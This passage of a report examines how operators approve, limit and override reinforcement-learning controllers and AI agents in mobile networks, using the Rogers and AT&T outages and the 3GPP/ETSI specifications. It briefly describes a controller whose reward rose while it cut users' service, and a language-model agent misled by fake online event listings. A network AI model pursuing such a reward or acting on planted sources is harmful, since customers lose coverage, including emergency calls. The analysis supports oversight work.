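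The **integrator** installs the software, connects it to the network and enters starting values, such as the load below which a cell may sleep. The integrator could be the supplier, a separate company or a team at the operator. This step is an inference from how such software works. An operator that never changes a starting value has in effect accepted it.

**Operator's radio engineers.** The 3GPP standards describe the limits that an operator can set on automatic handover tuning. Judging by their usual work, radio engineers probably choose these limits and those for cell sleep. They can set ranges only for the settings that the supplier's software lets them change.

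Many companies require approval from a change board, a group outside the team proposing the change. According to Xona Partners, a change rated low-risk at Rogers could skip laboratory tests and higher levels of approval. Operators would presumably put a learning controller through the same process. One operator might treat a new version of the controller's policy as a software upgrade, and another as a routine data update that needs no review.

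A board would also find the test results hard to judge. Li and colleagues want tests of how a controller copes with noisy measurements, unfamiliar conditions and deliberate attacks, and whether it avoids unintended behaviour. They say that how to test deep RL models in these ways is an open question. Because a simulator never matches a live network exactly, they also suggest a limited release before a wide one.

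The paper proposes retraining the controller after release if its reward falls below a set threshold. If software installs the retrained policy automatically, the board has not approved the version running the network. A reward threshold can also miss serious harm to a few people, such as the two users of the mountain-road cell, whose loss of service raised the reward.

**Operations centre.** Staff here monitor the network and respond to faults. Under the 3GPP rules on autonomy levels, a person's reviewed decision overrides the system's. Li and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline at the design stage, possibly the operator's existing method, that could take over if the RL controller starts to behave erratically. Presumably, the centre's staff have a control for this switch, know when to use it and can do so without asking the supplier.

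### What suppliers say about control and liability

In Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks*, representatives of the network equipment vendors Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung agree that operators should set the policies and permissions for AI agents. "The operator's policy must govern the outcome," says Oguz Sunay, Nokia's chief technology officer for AI and autonomous networks. He wants people to decide on governance and approval, and to leave routine actions to software.

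Akhil Gokul of Ericsson Americas argues that an operator can keep control even if a model runs on another company's computers. To do so, it must set the agent's goals and permissions, govern its access to data and keep authority over network changes. Samsung's Arjun Nanjundappa thinks operators should own the loop in which an agent reasons, acts and observes, and the agent's tools, memory and limits, but need not own every component. In his example, an agent may modify only one slice or restart one network function, which limits the damage from a bad repair.

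An operator can have full formal authority over a controller and still depend on the supplier to exercise it. Suppose the operator's policy forbids the controller to switch off the last cell that covers an area. The software needs a coverage map to apply that rule, and the supplier may maintain the map. If the map wrongly shows a second cell covering a mountain road, the software will allow a command to switch off the only cell that actually covers it. An engineer who reviews the command on the supplier's screen will see the same wrong map.

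Sunay describes a similar risk, which he calls an "intelligence gravity well". Operators used to depend on a supplier's hardware, but they could come to depend on the models, policies and context data that drive network decisions. A company that controls this context could have more influence over the network than the company that hosts its core software. Nokia and Ericsson both recommend open interfaces to reduce this dependence. Open interfaces would make it easier for an operator to replace an rApp, but would not reveal its reward weights or the conditions in which the supplier trained it.

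The operator can ask for this information before signing a contract. It would need the full list of actions, the default values, the reward, the test conditions and a promise of notice before each update. An operator with its own coverage data and test network could then check some of the supplier's claims. A small operator without these might have to trust the supplier or hire someone else to check.

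Liability is less settled than control. Nokia and Ericsson told Fierce Network that liability for an outage caused by an AI system's change depends on the design of the deployment, the commercial agreements, the authority given to the agent, the applicable law and the facts of the incident. Both stressed the need to record what the system did, why and under whose authority.

For example, a controller might put a cell to sleep at 55 per cent load and leave hundreds of people with poor service. The outcome for customers would be the same in each of these cases, but the facts that bear on liability would differ:

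- The supplier set the default threshold at 60 per cent, and the operator never changed it.
- The supplier recommended 40 per cent, and the operator's engineer raised it to 60 to meet an energy target.
- The operator set the threshold at 40 per cent, and an update from the supplier reset it to 60 without notice.

To tell these cases apart, investigators would need a history of the setting and of each software version that shows who approved every change. If the supplier keeps that history, the operator depends on a company with a stake in the dispute. Suppliers also stand to gain from the view that operators set the rules, since it could make operators easier to hold responsible when a rule fails.

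### What is known about live controllers

Liang, Tsampazi, Nagib and their colleagues ran their RL controllers in simulators or an emulator. The researchers chose the actions and limits themselves, so their papers can't show who would approve such a controller at an operator. Li and colleagues, who included BT staff, proposed a process rather than reporting on a live controller, and described RL as relatively immature in industry. If an operator published results from live RL control of antenna tilt, transmit power or cell sleep, outsiders could judge the controller's performance. To judge the approval process, they would also need to know the permitted settings, the limits and who can override the controller.

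There is more public information about a language-model agent. Deutsche Telekom has announced that its RAN Guardian is live and can make changes to its mobile network. The system, which the company built with Google's Gemini 2.5 model, prepares the network for public events in Germany. It has three main parts:

1. One agent searches online directories and social media for coming events, and estimates their size and location. It then checks the information automatically.
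2. A second agent compares the expected traffic with the capacity of nearby antennas. It also monitors the network in real time and recommends changes if needed.
3. A third agent carries out the changes, for example by reallocating network resources or adjusting configurations. It records its actions and their outcomes.

| Question | What the announcement discloses |
|---|---|
| What can it change? | Network resources and configurations, with no list of settings |
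| What limits apply? | Not disclosed |
| What are the results? | Work that took about an hour now takes a few minutes |
| Who approves its actions or its limits? | Not disclosed |
| Who can override it? | Not disclosed |

The announcement gives no figures for dropped calls or data rates before and after, so the time saved does not show whether customers got better service. An outsider also can't tell whether an engineer approves each recommendation from the second agent, approved a class of changes in advance, or only reads the record afterwards. Deutsche Telekom may well have strict limits and named approvers that it has not published.

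A sleep controller acts on measurements from the network, but RAN Guardian also relies on public web pages that anyone can write. If someone advertised a fake concert and the automatic check missed it, the system could take capacity from a busy area and move it to a place nearby with no crowd. Whoever approves the agent therefore has to approve its sources as well as its actions, or limit how much capacity it can move based on an online listing.

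The supplier and operator also have different roles in RAN Guardian than in an rApp that the operator buys ready-made. Deutsche Telekom credits its own development teams with the work, so it made many of the design choices, but Google supplied the underlying model. A later Gemini model might choose different changes from the same data, so Deutsche Telekom would need to approve RAN Guardian again as a new version, even if nobody had changed the agents' tools or instructions.

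### Two outages that followed approved procedures or broke them

Outages provide better evidence than announcements of how approval works, because regulators can ask operators for details. Both outages below began with changes made by the operators' own staff, and there is no sign that RL played a part in either. The figures for AT&T come from *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), for which the FCC, the US communications regulator, examined AT&T's outage reports and interviewed its staff.

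| | Rogers, July 2022 | AT&T, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Staff removed a filter, and routing data overwhelmed the core routers | An employee added a wrongly configured network element |
| Scale | More than 12 million customers in Canada | More than 125 million registered devices in the US |
| Duration | About 26 hours | At least 12 hours |
| Failed approval step | A "low" risk rating removed the need for senior approval and laboratory tests | A required peer review did not take place |

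Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade to its core network, which carried both mobile and fixed-line traffic. At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July, while tidying up the configuration of a group of routers, staff deleted the filter that limited the routing information these routers passed to the core. Within two minutes, the core began to fail. The core routers had no limit on how much routing data they would accept. Xona Partners concluded that such a limit could have prevented the failure.

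The outage also stopped many emergency calls. Rogers' radio cells stayed on, and because phones could still detect them, they did not automatically switch to a rival network for 911 calls. Some calls got through on Rogers' older 2G and 3G equipment, and some newer phones found another network themselves. An impact limit that counted only the cells on air would have missed most of this harm.

### How Rogers' risk rating fell

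In its *Commission Letter addressed to Ted Woodhead (Rogers Communications Canada Inc.)*, Canada's regulator, the CRTC, asked Rogers how it had classified the change that caused the outage and whether it was high-risk. According to Xona's review, Rogers rated the upgrade as high-risk at the start, later changes in the series as medium, and the change that caused the outage as low. An algorithm lowered the rating because earlier changes had succeeded.

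The low rating meant that staff did not have to seek higher approval, carry out extra checks or test the change in a laboratory. Xona considered this against industry practice, under which a change to how routing information reaches the core is high-risk and needs a laboratory test. Rogers' process for auditing changes also failed to flag the error. Parts of the published review are blacked out, including details of the audits and later organisational changes, so it is unclear who approved the algorithm or who could have overruled its rating.

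Five successful phases were weak evidence that the sixth would be safe. Even if every phase had carried the same risk, a change that fails 45 per cent of the time would still succeed five times in a row about one time in 20. The phases also involved different changes, and upgrading one part of a network successfully is little evidence that deleting a filter in another is safe.

Past success can also lower the estimated chance of failure, but not the harm a failure would cause. If 12 million customers had all lost service for the full 26 hours, the loss would have been 312 million user-hours. A one-in-a-million chance of a failure that size has an expected loss of 312 user-hours, and five successes can't show that the chance is anywhere near that low.

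ETSI's list of trusted control loops could lead to the same mistake, because it also reduces checks on the basis of past success. A sleep controller might switch off capacity cells 10,000 times without harm and be added to the list. Its first attempt to switch off the only cell in a valley would then go unchecked. An operator could avoid this by counting past success only towards similar actions, and by rating any action that could remove emergency coverage as high-risk regardless of the controller's record.

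Rogers has since written a new risk algorithm. According to Xona, it would have classed the change that caused the outage as high-risk and required a stricter audit and approval from the company's technical hierarchy. Xona calls the algorithm complex and says only use will show how well it works.

Under the new system, laboratory tests can lower a change's rating. This is reasonable if the laboratory closely matches the live network, but Xona could not assess how comprehensive the tests were. BIV's *CRTC posts independent report on Rogers outage, says company made necessary changes* reports that, according to a Rogers representative, the company had added AI-based simulation to its testing and monitoring. If a simulation's result can lower the rating, the operator has to approve the simulator too, because an error in it could let a change skip human review.

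### When the operations centre could not stop the change

The last link in the chain also failed at Rogers, because its engineers reached their equipment through a management network that depended on the failed core. Many of them also used Rogers phones to talk to each other. The company had to send staff and other operators' SIM cards to remote sites, and took about 14 hours to find the cause.

Part of the delay came from making several changes on the same night. Engineers had two change records to consider and first tried to reverse the wrong change. On a network with ten learning controllers, staff might face thousands of recent changes and several possible causes. They need a way to stop all the controllers at once and return to a known set of rules, over a connection the controllers can't affect. They also need authority to do this before anyone has proved which controller is at fault,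 because waiting for proof could prolong the outage.

### The review that AT&T skipped

AT&T's design and installation procedures called for peer review, whereas Rogers' low rating did not require a review. At 2:42 a.m. on 22 February, during a routine maintenance window, an AT&T employee added a network element whose configuration did not follow those procedures. The outage began three minutes later. It blocked more than 92 million voice calls and prevented more than 25,000 calls to emergency centres.

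The FCC found that AT&T had failed to follow its own procedures and had too few controls to ensure that changes affecting the core network were approved. It also criticised the tests before and after installation. According to BTW Media, one employee had misconfigured the network element and another had loaded the change. Two people handled the change, but loading it did not amount to a review. The same could happen if one engineer sets a controller's threshold and another installs the file without examining it.

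Broadband Breakfast's *February AT&T Outage Blocked 92 Million Calls FCC Says* reports that AT&T has since barred maintenance work until someone confirms that the required peer reviews are complete. Software could enforce a similar rule for a learning controller. The approver would sign a digital fingerprint of the policy, its permitted actions and its limits, and the RIC would run only the version with that fingerprint. This would prevent someone from installing an unreviewed version by mistake, but it could not show that the approver had understood what they signed.

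An automatic safeguard made AT&T's outage national. After other network elements spread the configuration error, the network shut down all its connections to contain it, which cut off every user. BTW Media argues that a protective mechanism needs its own governance if its safe state removes an essential service. Whoever approves a controller's fallback should therefore hold it to the same impact limits as the controller's other actions. Those limits would usually allow a fallback that wakes every cell but rule out one that disconnects every phone.

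### Do change boards make changes safer?

The best-known survey evidence counts against more formal approval, although both outages might seem to favour it. The evidence comes from DORA, a research group now at Google Cloud that studies how companies release and run software. For *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), DORA asked almost 1,000 people about their organisations' practices. DevOps joins software development with operations and favours small, frequent releases.

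Respondents whose organisations required approval from an outside board or senior manager for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that this approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It did find support for the idea that extra approvals could do harm by slowing the process, so that teams release larger batches less often and those batches are more likely to fail.

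This could easily happen with a sleep controller. If the change board meets once a month, engineers have a reason to combine a new policy, longer hours and 200 more cells in one request. If service then gets worse, they will struggle to tell which change caused it, as Rogers' engineers did.

The survey offers limited evidence about telecoms, because only about 3 per cent of respondents, or roughly 30 people, worked in the industry. DORA recruited respondents through email lists, social media and word of mouth, and acknowledges that the sample is probably limited to organisations already familiar with DevOps. Respondents reported on their own organisations at a single point in time, so the survey can't establish whether boards caused the poor performance. Organisations with frequent failures may have added boards in response, and DORA observes that companies often react to problems by adding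 approvals.

The 2.6 figure also depends on DORA's definition of performance, which combines how often an organisation releases software, how long a change takes to reach customers, how often changes fail and how long recovery takes. A board that delays every change will lower the first two scores even if it prevents some failures. The separate finding on failed changes avoids this problem, but it counts failures without weighing their severity, so a brief fault on one website and an outage for 12 million people each count as one. A board that prevented one national outage in ten years could be well worth having without visibly changing the failure rate.

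DORA's alternative is review by a colleague on the same team, together with automatic tests and limits. This still prevents any one person from controlling a change from start to finish. AT&T's procedures required something much closer to this than to a board, so the AT&T outage shows that skipping review is dangerous but doesn't show that outsiders must do the review. Nobody can know whether a senior reviewer at Rogers would have noticed the risk of deleting the filter, and DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications.

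The argument for independent review is that colleagues often share the same assumptions and targets. If a radio team has to save 10 per cent of its energy, two of its engineers may accept a threshold that someone responsible for emergency calls would reject. After the Rogers outage, Xona recommended that audits of changes involve several teams, such as engineering, operations and project management, and also the supplier for critical equipment such as the core. The supplier knows its product best, but it can't give an independent opinion on whether its own controller is safe to buy or expand.

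In practice, the two positions are closer than they seem. DORA also advises software operators to identify high-risk changes early and give them extra scrutiny, and it keeps a role for boards in decisions that trade speed against business risk. An operator could let a colleague review a small threshold change while software checks that it stays within an approved range. A new class of actions, a higher impact limit or the first release of a controller would go to reviewers from outside the team, including someone who is responsible for emergency calls and has no energy target to meet.

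The weak point in this arrangement is the rule that sorts changes into the two groups. Rogers had such a rule, and it assigned a change to the easier approval route when it shouldn't have. The outside reviewers should approve the sorting rule and regularly examine a random sample of the changes it has rated as low-risk. If 2 per cent of those ratings were wrong, a sample of 150 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the errors.

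## What the telecoms standards specify

Rogers wrote its own rule for sorting changes by risk. An operator that lets a learning controller change its network has to write many more rules of this kind. Telecoms standards could help by providing a field for a limit, setting its value, specifying who approves it, or requiring a record of what the controller did.

The latest 3GPP specifications define many fields but set almost no values for them. In practice, the approver is the person or other software with permission to write to a field. The recommended records identify the software that made a change, but not the person who allowed it.

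### Specifications, reports and drafts

A telecoms standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires someone to follow it. An operator can bind its supplier to a standard by naming it in the purchase contract, but not every document from a standards body is suitable for this.

| Document | Standing |
|---|---|
| 3GPP technical specification | Can contain mandatory requirements for products that claim to comply |
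| 3GPP technical report | Studies a subject and contains no mandatory requirements |
| ETSI group report | Gives the views of the members who took part in one group |
| Recommendation from ITU-T, the UN telecoms agency's standards arm, such as Y.3061 on autonomous networks | Voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it |
| Report from NGMN, an alliance led by operators | Advises suppliers and standards bodies |
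| Individual draft submitted to the IETF, which standardises internet protocols | Proposes something on its authors' behalf, without the IETF's endorsement |

Even in a 3GPP specification, much of the text is optional. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. 3GPP also labels each data field as mandatory or optional for suppliers to build into their software. Operators can often leave a mandatory field empty.

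The two specifications that matter most for learning controllers are TS 28.567, which covers closed control loops, and TS 28.105, which covers the training and use of machine-learning models. ETSI reissued the current versions of both in October 2025.

### Fields for limiting a closed control loop

ETSI's definition of a closed control loop allows any method of making decisions, so it includes both a reinforcement-learning sleep controller and a language-model agent that changes the network without asking for approval.

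These are the main fields an operator could use to limit such a loop.

| Field | What it controls | Must products support it? | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `administrativeState` | Whether anyone may use the loop | Yes | Locked |
| `desiredBehavior` | Whether the loop acts, only recommends or does nothing | No | None |
| `cCLActionTrigger` | The conditions under which it may act | Yes | None |
| `objectParameters` | The settings in its scope | Yes | None |
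| `scopeOutcomes` | The results wanted in its scope | Yes | None |
| `toleranceLimits` | How much change is acceptable after one of its actions | Yes | None |

A loop's control scope, which 3GPP also calls its action-space, lists the network elements and settings the loop may change. It can also include an area or a time, such as every Saturday at 2:00 in one of ETSI's examples. If an operator wants a loop to put only cells 12, 15 and 31 to sleep, and only at night, the operator can therefore write this part of the permitted action set in a standard form.

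`objectParameters` holds the names of settings but not the values each one may take, so an operator can't use it to specify a range. A control loop with a handover offset in its scope could set that offset to any value the equipment accepts, unless the operator adds another limit, such as the maximum deviation that 3GPP defines for automatic handover tuning.

The specification is also inconsistent about who can change a scope. Its text and one of its requirements allow a management service consumer (the person or software using the management interface) to configure scopes. But the table of fields makes a scope's description and its list of settings read-only for that consumer. If a supplier followed the table, the operator could use this interface to read the list of cells but not to remove a cell from it.

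`scopeOutcomes` comes closer to an impact limit. ETSI's examples of desired outcomes include a load below 80 per cent and a data rate above 10 gigabits per second, but the field stores only the name of a measurement and a number, so it doesn't show whether 80 is a maximum or a minimum. The specification does not require a loop to stop when it misses the figure. 3GPP defines statistics for how often a loop breaches a requirement and how long it takes to recover, and the operator has to decide how to respond.

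A condition on when the loop may act would protect customers better because it applies before the change. For example, the operator might want the loop to put a cell to sleep only while the coverage cell's load is under 40 per cent. Products must support a field for such conditions, `cCLActionTrigger`. ETSI explains that such conditions let a consumer supervise a loop without following every decision.

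But the field refers to a data class that has entries for the conditions under which software creates or assembles a loop, but none for the conditions under which the loop acts. Suppliers have to add the missing entries themselves, so an operator that changes supplier may have to rewrite its rules.

The last field, `toleranceLimits`, gives the acceptable percentage change as a whole number from 0 to 100. A loop attaches this limit to its plan so that other loops don't undo the plan's effect. A limit of 20 per cent allows a setting of 5 dB to change by 1 dB, but a setting of 0 dB can't change at all, because 20 per cent of zero is zero. If each new plan starts from the latest value, four successive increases of 20 per cent will more than double a setting.

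### Switching a loop on

`administrativeState` is the field in the specification closest to an approval. ETSI describes it as the permission or prohibition to use the loop. It is the only field in the table above with a default value, "Locked", so somebody has to unlock a new loop before it can be used. They can lock it again to withdraw permission.

The consumer that sets this field can be software, so an operator that wants a person to make the decision has to restrict the right to unlock loops. 3GPP also allows software to create loops automatically, so the operator should withhold that right from the software that creates them.

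An operator could define a threshold for a network measurement, and the management system would create a control loop when the measurement crossed it. The system may then notify the consumer of the conditions that triggered the loop. ETSI gives the example of a request for a new energy-saving loop for 10,000 cells, which suggests that a single request could cover many cells.

Once someone has unlocked a loop, `desiredBehavior` determines what the loop does with its decisions. `DECISION_ACTIVATION` lets it carry them out. `NOTIFY_RCOMMENDATION` (misspelled in 3GPP's table) makes it send each recommendation to the consumer, who decides whether to apply it. `DO_NOTHING` stops the loop from doing either.

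An operator could run a new sleep controller in recommendation mode for a month and check its proposals against the coverage map before letting it act. But the field is optional, so an operator that wants this trial has to ask for the mode when buying the product.

The specification lists 54 requirements, of which 51 use "should" and three use "shall". Two of those three concern loops that deal with faults. The third requires the management system to be able to configure a new loop's profile using information from past loops. In ETSI's description, software compares the new loop's goals with the older profiles and computes the new loop's complete profile, including its control scope. This mandatory 3GPP capability therefore allows software to work out which actions the loop may take.

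Inheriting an old loop's scope could save engineers a lot of work on 10,000 cells, but it could also carry over an approval that no longer makes sense. Suppose the old loop was allowed to switch off a cell in a valley because a second cell covered the same ground. If the operator has since removed the second cell, a new loop with the same scope could cut off the valley. The operator would need to check each inherited scope against current coverage before unlocking the loop.

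3GPP also allows suppliers to sell "closed-box" loops, which come already assembled. The consumer can use the external controls, such as the one that defines scopes, but can't reach the components inside. A supplier might be able to replace the model in such a loop without changing any field the operator can see, so the operator would depend on its contract for notice.

### Escalation to other software

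3GPP's rules for loops that maintain service quality are older. ETSI's *LTE; 5G; Management and orchestration; Management services for communication service assurance; Requirements* (2024) is their Release 18 edition. The 2023 edition allowed a person to take over decisions from a loop that could not meet its goal.

The newer closed-loop specification has a different procedure, based on the loop's confidence in its own decision:

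1. The consumer sets a confidence threshold, for example on a scale from 0 to 10, and chooses a recipient for escalated decisions.
2. The loop analyses the situation, makes a decision and calculates its confidence.
3. If the confidence reaches the threshold, the loop carries out the decision. If not, it sends the proposed change to the recipient.
4. The recipient considers the request and reports the outcome to the loop.

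ETSI expects the recipient to usually be another closed loop, but it could be another decision-maker, such as a machine-learning function. The recipient might have a wider view of the network, more actions available or a larger model. In ETSI's example, an energy-saving loop can't decide the order in which to switch off cells after some have failed, so it passes the problem to a loop that handles recovery.

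The procedure does not mention a human recipient. An operator can have a person receive escalations through a management tool, but the procedure does not require this. The recipient could be as unsuitable as the first loop, for instance if both rely on the same wrong coverage map.

ETSI leaves the threshold to the consumer, who could base it on how sensitive the operation is and how much they trust the loop. It lets each supplier decide how to calculate confidence, so a confidence of 8 could mean different things in two suppliers' products. One supplier might base the figure on how often similar actions succeeded in simulation, and the other on how far the best action's expected reward exceeds the next best's.

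A controller's confidence in an action is also a poor guide to how much harm the action could do. A controller that puts idle cells to sleep might have very high confidence that a cell with no traffic can be switched off, and its training might support that. But if the cell provides the only emergency coverage on a mountain road, the decision needs review, and a rule that escalates only low-confidence decisions would miss it. Operators should therefore add rules that escalate actions based on their possible effect on service, regardless of the controller's confidence.

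### Is there a check before a change takes effect?

In its closed-loop specification, ETSI considers it desirable for a loop to report a planned change to the consumer to avoid conflicts, along with the predicted improvement and the loop's confidence in the decision. The consumer can then allow the change or return it with the criteria it failed, and the loop can revise its plan and try again. Sharma, the Ericsson engineer who proposed scoring each action, claims that no step in the standards validates a controller's output before it takes effect. Taken literally, that claim is too strong for this specification.

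This is a check on an output before it reaches the network, and a person could do it if the loop were slow enough. The recommendation mode in `desiredBehavior` provides another. ETSI also advises that loops make small, smooth changes where the impact is unclear, and large ones only when the impact is certain to be positive, but it doesn't define "small" or "large".

Sharma's claim is much stronger if it means that the standards don't require any step to protect customers from a single harmful action. The check on plans is only recommended, trusted loops can skip it, and it is meant to stop loops from interfering with each other. If a sleep controller is the only loop in its area, a check for conflicts would not prevent it from switching off the last cell there.

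The specification gives the consumer more power after the change. It recommends that a consumer be able to receive details of each action, grade it and ask for its reversal, though the loop carries on without waiting for this feedback. The consumer can also update the loop so that it never changes a particular part of the network again. An operator could use this to protect the mountain-road cell, but only after someone noticed that the cell had gone to sleep.

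### Training a controller on a live network

The other main specification, ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025), has a section on reinforcement learning. The section divides the controller into a part that learns and a part that chooses actions. In online mode, the learning part learns from the network's response while the other part is acting on the network. In offline mode, another system records states, actions and rewards, and the controller learns from the recording.

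Release 19 does not support online mode, in which a new version of the policy may go straight into use without separate testing or anyone ordering its deployment. Excluding this mode avoids a serious problem for approval. For a controller trained offline, testing and emulation before use are optional (the wording is "may"), so an operator that wants these steps has to require them.

Offline training does not remove the risk of exploration. A recording shows what happened after the actions somebody took, and tells the controller little about actions that nobody tried. To learn about those, someone has to try them in a simulator or on customers. ETSI accepts that exploration may harm a working network, and describes three protections:

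- The controller explores only within a controlled range of configurations.
- The consumer can set an area, a time window and requirements for network performance, such as a lower bound or a maximum rate of deterioration.
- If the controller behaves unexpectedly, a fallback switches to a method without RL, returns to the previous time step or ends the process.

The first protection is a permitted action set, and the second includes an impact limit. The text gives no figures for either, and it doesn't specify how to average the performance measurements. An average across the whole network could hide a severe local failure. Suppose customers make a million calls a day and 1 per cent of them fail. A limit of 10 per cent on deterioration would allow 1,000 more failures a day. If people in one valley make 1,000 calls a day, all of those calls could fail without breaching the limit.

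3GPP does not intend to standardise rewards, states or actions. It may define a measurement such as energy use or data rate, but each supplier decides how to turn it into a reward. The consumer can guide that choice by naming the performance measures it cares about. For the sleep controller that Liang and colleagues trained, an operator could ask the supplier to consider both power and dissatisfied users, but the supplier would still choose the weight of 5.

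Some of the specification's mandatory requirements would help an operator approve a model. A product must let an authorised consumer see the contexts in which each available model was trained, and choose between models. The operator could then see, for example, that a supplier had trained a sleep controller on city traffic before offering it for a rural area, but could not see the reward used in training.

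The specification also explains how to validate a model during training, but validation is weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere, because the training and validation data normally come from the same dataset. If a supplier has only winter traffic data, it will validate the model on winter traffic, and August traffic in a seaside town could still differ from anything in the dataset.

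The suggested performance indicators, such as accuracy and mean squared error, measure how well a model predicts. They suit a model that forecasts the load on a cell, because engineers can compare the forecast with the actual load. When a controller chooses which cells to switch off, there is often no correct answer to compare its choice with, and none of these indicators measures failed calls, so an approver needs to test service quality separately.

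Retraining can begin without a new approval. The consumer can set thresholds that trigger it, and the training system can also start it when new data arrive. The system must then give the authorised consumer the new version number. 3GPP treats loading the model onto the network as a separate step, and an operator could require a person to approve that step.

Most of these requirements use the word "authorised", but in a note on sharing knowledge between models, ETSI says that authorising consumers is outside the document's scope. The operator has to decide who or what counts as authorised, whether that is an engineer, a supplier's employee or another program.

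### What the records contain

ETSI recommends that an authorised consumer be able to obtain the previous values of a setting and the identity of the management function responsible for each change. From this history, an investigator could tell whether the sleep controller or the load balancer switched a cell off, but not who unlocked the controller or approved its limits.

The closed-loop specification also defines a class of records for past loops. Each record identifies the loop and includes the consumer's satisfaction score, the requirements the loop breached, when it breached them, and the actions it took in response. The record has no field for an approver, the measurements the loop acted on, or the model version. It also omits actions that breached no requirement, such as an ordinary decision to put a cell to sleep.

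Another class, `CCLReport`, contains a loop's reported results and can outlast the loop. 3GPP defines only fault management content for it. A supplier of an energy-saving loop can presumably add its own fields, but two suppliers' reports might then have little in common.

TS 28.105 is stricter about training. The training system must provide the results to the consumer and give a retrained model a version number. The specification also includes a use case for keeping a history of a model's outputs and their context. An operator could combine these records with the history of settings to trace a network change to a particular model version. The operator would still need to add the person or committee that approved that version.

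Notifications about changes to a loop's own fields are optional, so a compliant product might not send one when an engineer loosens a condition on the loop's actions. Operators should ask for these notifications, because a record of every action is much less useful if nobody knows which limits applied at the time.

### O-RAN and ETSI's zero-touch group

Operators can also state limits in the O-RAN Alliance's A1 policies, but the template check in the O-RAN SC software does not detect tampering. If an attacker changed an rApp's output from 20 per cent to 100 per cent, and the template allowed both values, the altered value would pass the check.

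O-RAN requires offline validation, according to Cinemre and colleagues, while 3GPP makes testing and emulation optional. But how strict O-RAN's requirement is depends on what a controller must do to pass. A supplier could validate a sleep controller on average data rates, while an operator might care more about whether any village loses coverage.

Besides reissuing 3GPP texts, ETSI does its own work on automation through a group called Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM). The group's specification *Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM); Closed-Loop Automation; Part 1* (2021) includes technical features for "closed-loop governance", which covers a loop's lifecycle. Governance here means the controls through which a person or another system manages a loop. It does not imply that the operator has a committee or a responsible manager.

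The third part of the series, ETSI's *Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM); Closed-Loop Automation; Part 3* (2023), covers advanced topics and has less authority. It is a group report and, according to its title page, does not necessarily represent the views of all ETSI members. A supplier that cites it as proof of compliance has shown much less than one that meets a mandatory requirement in a specification.

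### Who writes and approves the text

Companies, research institutes and public bodies join 3GPP through a regional standards organisation such as ETSI. They send proposed text to a working group, which discusses it and usually decides by consensus. If the members can't agree, they can vote, and a proposal needs 71 per cent of the votes cast to pass. A volunteer called a rapporteur maintains the draft.

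One working group, SA5, is responsible for both specifications. 3GPP's *Management and orchestration; Management Aspects of Closed Control Loops* lists Stephen Mwanje of Nokia as the rapporteur for closed loops, and its *Management and orchestration; Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* lists Yizhi Yao of the chip maker Intel as the rapporteur for machine learning. Rapporteurs edit what the group agrees and can't impose their own text, but their affiliations show which companies pay for the work.

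The closed-loop specification was created in January 2025 and published about nine months later. One of the late changes came from Huawei's *Rel-19 pCR TS 28.567 Remove the descriptions related to target and goal*, which proposed deleting the words "target" and "goal", citing consensus at earlier meetings.

The published text is still rough. Several definitions contain the word "goalrequirement", which looks like a leftover from that change. The specification lists four kinds of scope but then defines six, one of them twice. The allowed values for the type of loop are still marked for further study. An operator that names this version in a contract would have to resolve these points with its supplier or wait for a corrected version.

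Nokia and Huawei sell network equipment, and the published specification includes the record of conflicts that Nokia proposed. Suppliers know what their products can do, so their involvement makes the text more practical. They also benefit from broad fields and few fixed values, because almost any product can then comply. These examples don't show how often operators propose text or how they vote, and operators may want the same freedom for their own reasons. Five operators founded the O-RAN Alliance in 2018, so they can organise when they want something different.

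### Should standards set minimum limits?

The best argument for letting operators set each limit's value is that the same value has different effects in different places, such as a city with overlapping cells and a valley with only one. The operator's engineers, unlike a standards committee, have the coverage maps and traffic records needed to choose a suitable value.

A bad common value would also be hard to correct. Suppliers would build it into many products and wouldn't change it until 3GPP agreed on a new text. Some operators might treat the minimum as sufficient and stop looking for their own risks. TS 28.567 slightly reflects this difficulty in a note that it doesn't specify how to set the thresholds for a fall in performance.

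The argument for common minimums starts from the fact that most of the fields for limits have no default in the standard. The supplier's software or the integrator therefore has to provide a value if nobody else chooses one. A large operator can review these values, but a small one may not have the staff, and its customers cannot find out what limits apply to them.

An operator's weak limits can also affect other operators. In countries where phones can place emergency calls over a rival's network, an operator that switches off too many cells shifts some of its emergency calls to its rivals, which then bear part of the risk of a limit they never saw. This is a reason for a common rule on emergency coverage, even if operators still decide for themselves how slow a video download may become.

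3GPP members have already agreed on numerical limits for automatic handover tuning, but the ranges they allow are loose. Limits that have to suit every network will often be too wide to protect individual networks.

The stronger case is for common rules that do not depend on local radio conditions. Since new loops already start locked, 3GPP could forbid anyone to unlock a loop until values have been set for its performance limits and the conditions under which it may act. It could also require the record to include the name of the person who approved those values. Operators would still choose every value, and a careless operator could enter meaningless ones, but an investigator would then know who had approved them.

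A rule against removing an area's last emergency coverage would be harder to write than a universal load threshold, because 3GPP would have to define coverage and allow for maintenance and failures. It would still be more useful, because it would protect emergency coverage in a valley as well as in a city. The table shows how far 3GPP's present rules are from setting such minimums.

| 3GPP's rules on | Can an operator express a limit? | Does 3GPP set a value? | Does it name an approver? | Does it require a record? |
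|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed control loops (TS 28.567) | Yes, but without ranges for settings or a complete format for conditions on acting | No, though new loops start locked | No; a person or software can unlock a loop | It recommends a history of settings and of the software that changed them |
| Reinforcement learning (TS 28.105) | Yes, on the settings a controller explores and the loss of performance | No | No; it leaves authorisation out of scope | It requires training results and version numbers |
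| Automatic handover tuning | Yes, on the size and frequency of changes | Only the widest range: 10 dB either way, and zero to one week between changes | No; the management system sets both limits | The history recommended in TS 28.567 would include these changes |

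## What the law requires of operators and regulators

3GPP's specifications let each operator decide who may unlock a learning controller, and telecoms and AI laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States mostly do the same. Operators must take precautions and report serious outages, but the rules described below do not require them to get a regulator's approval before using a sleep controller on a live network.

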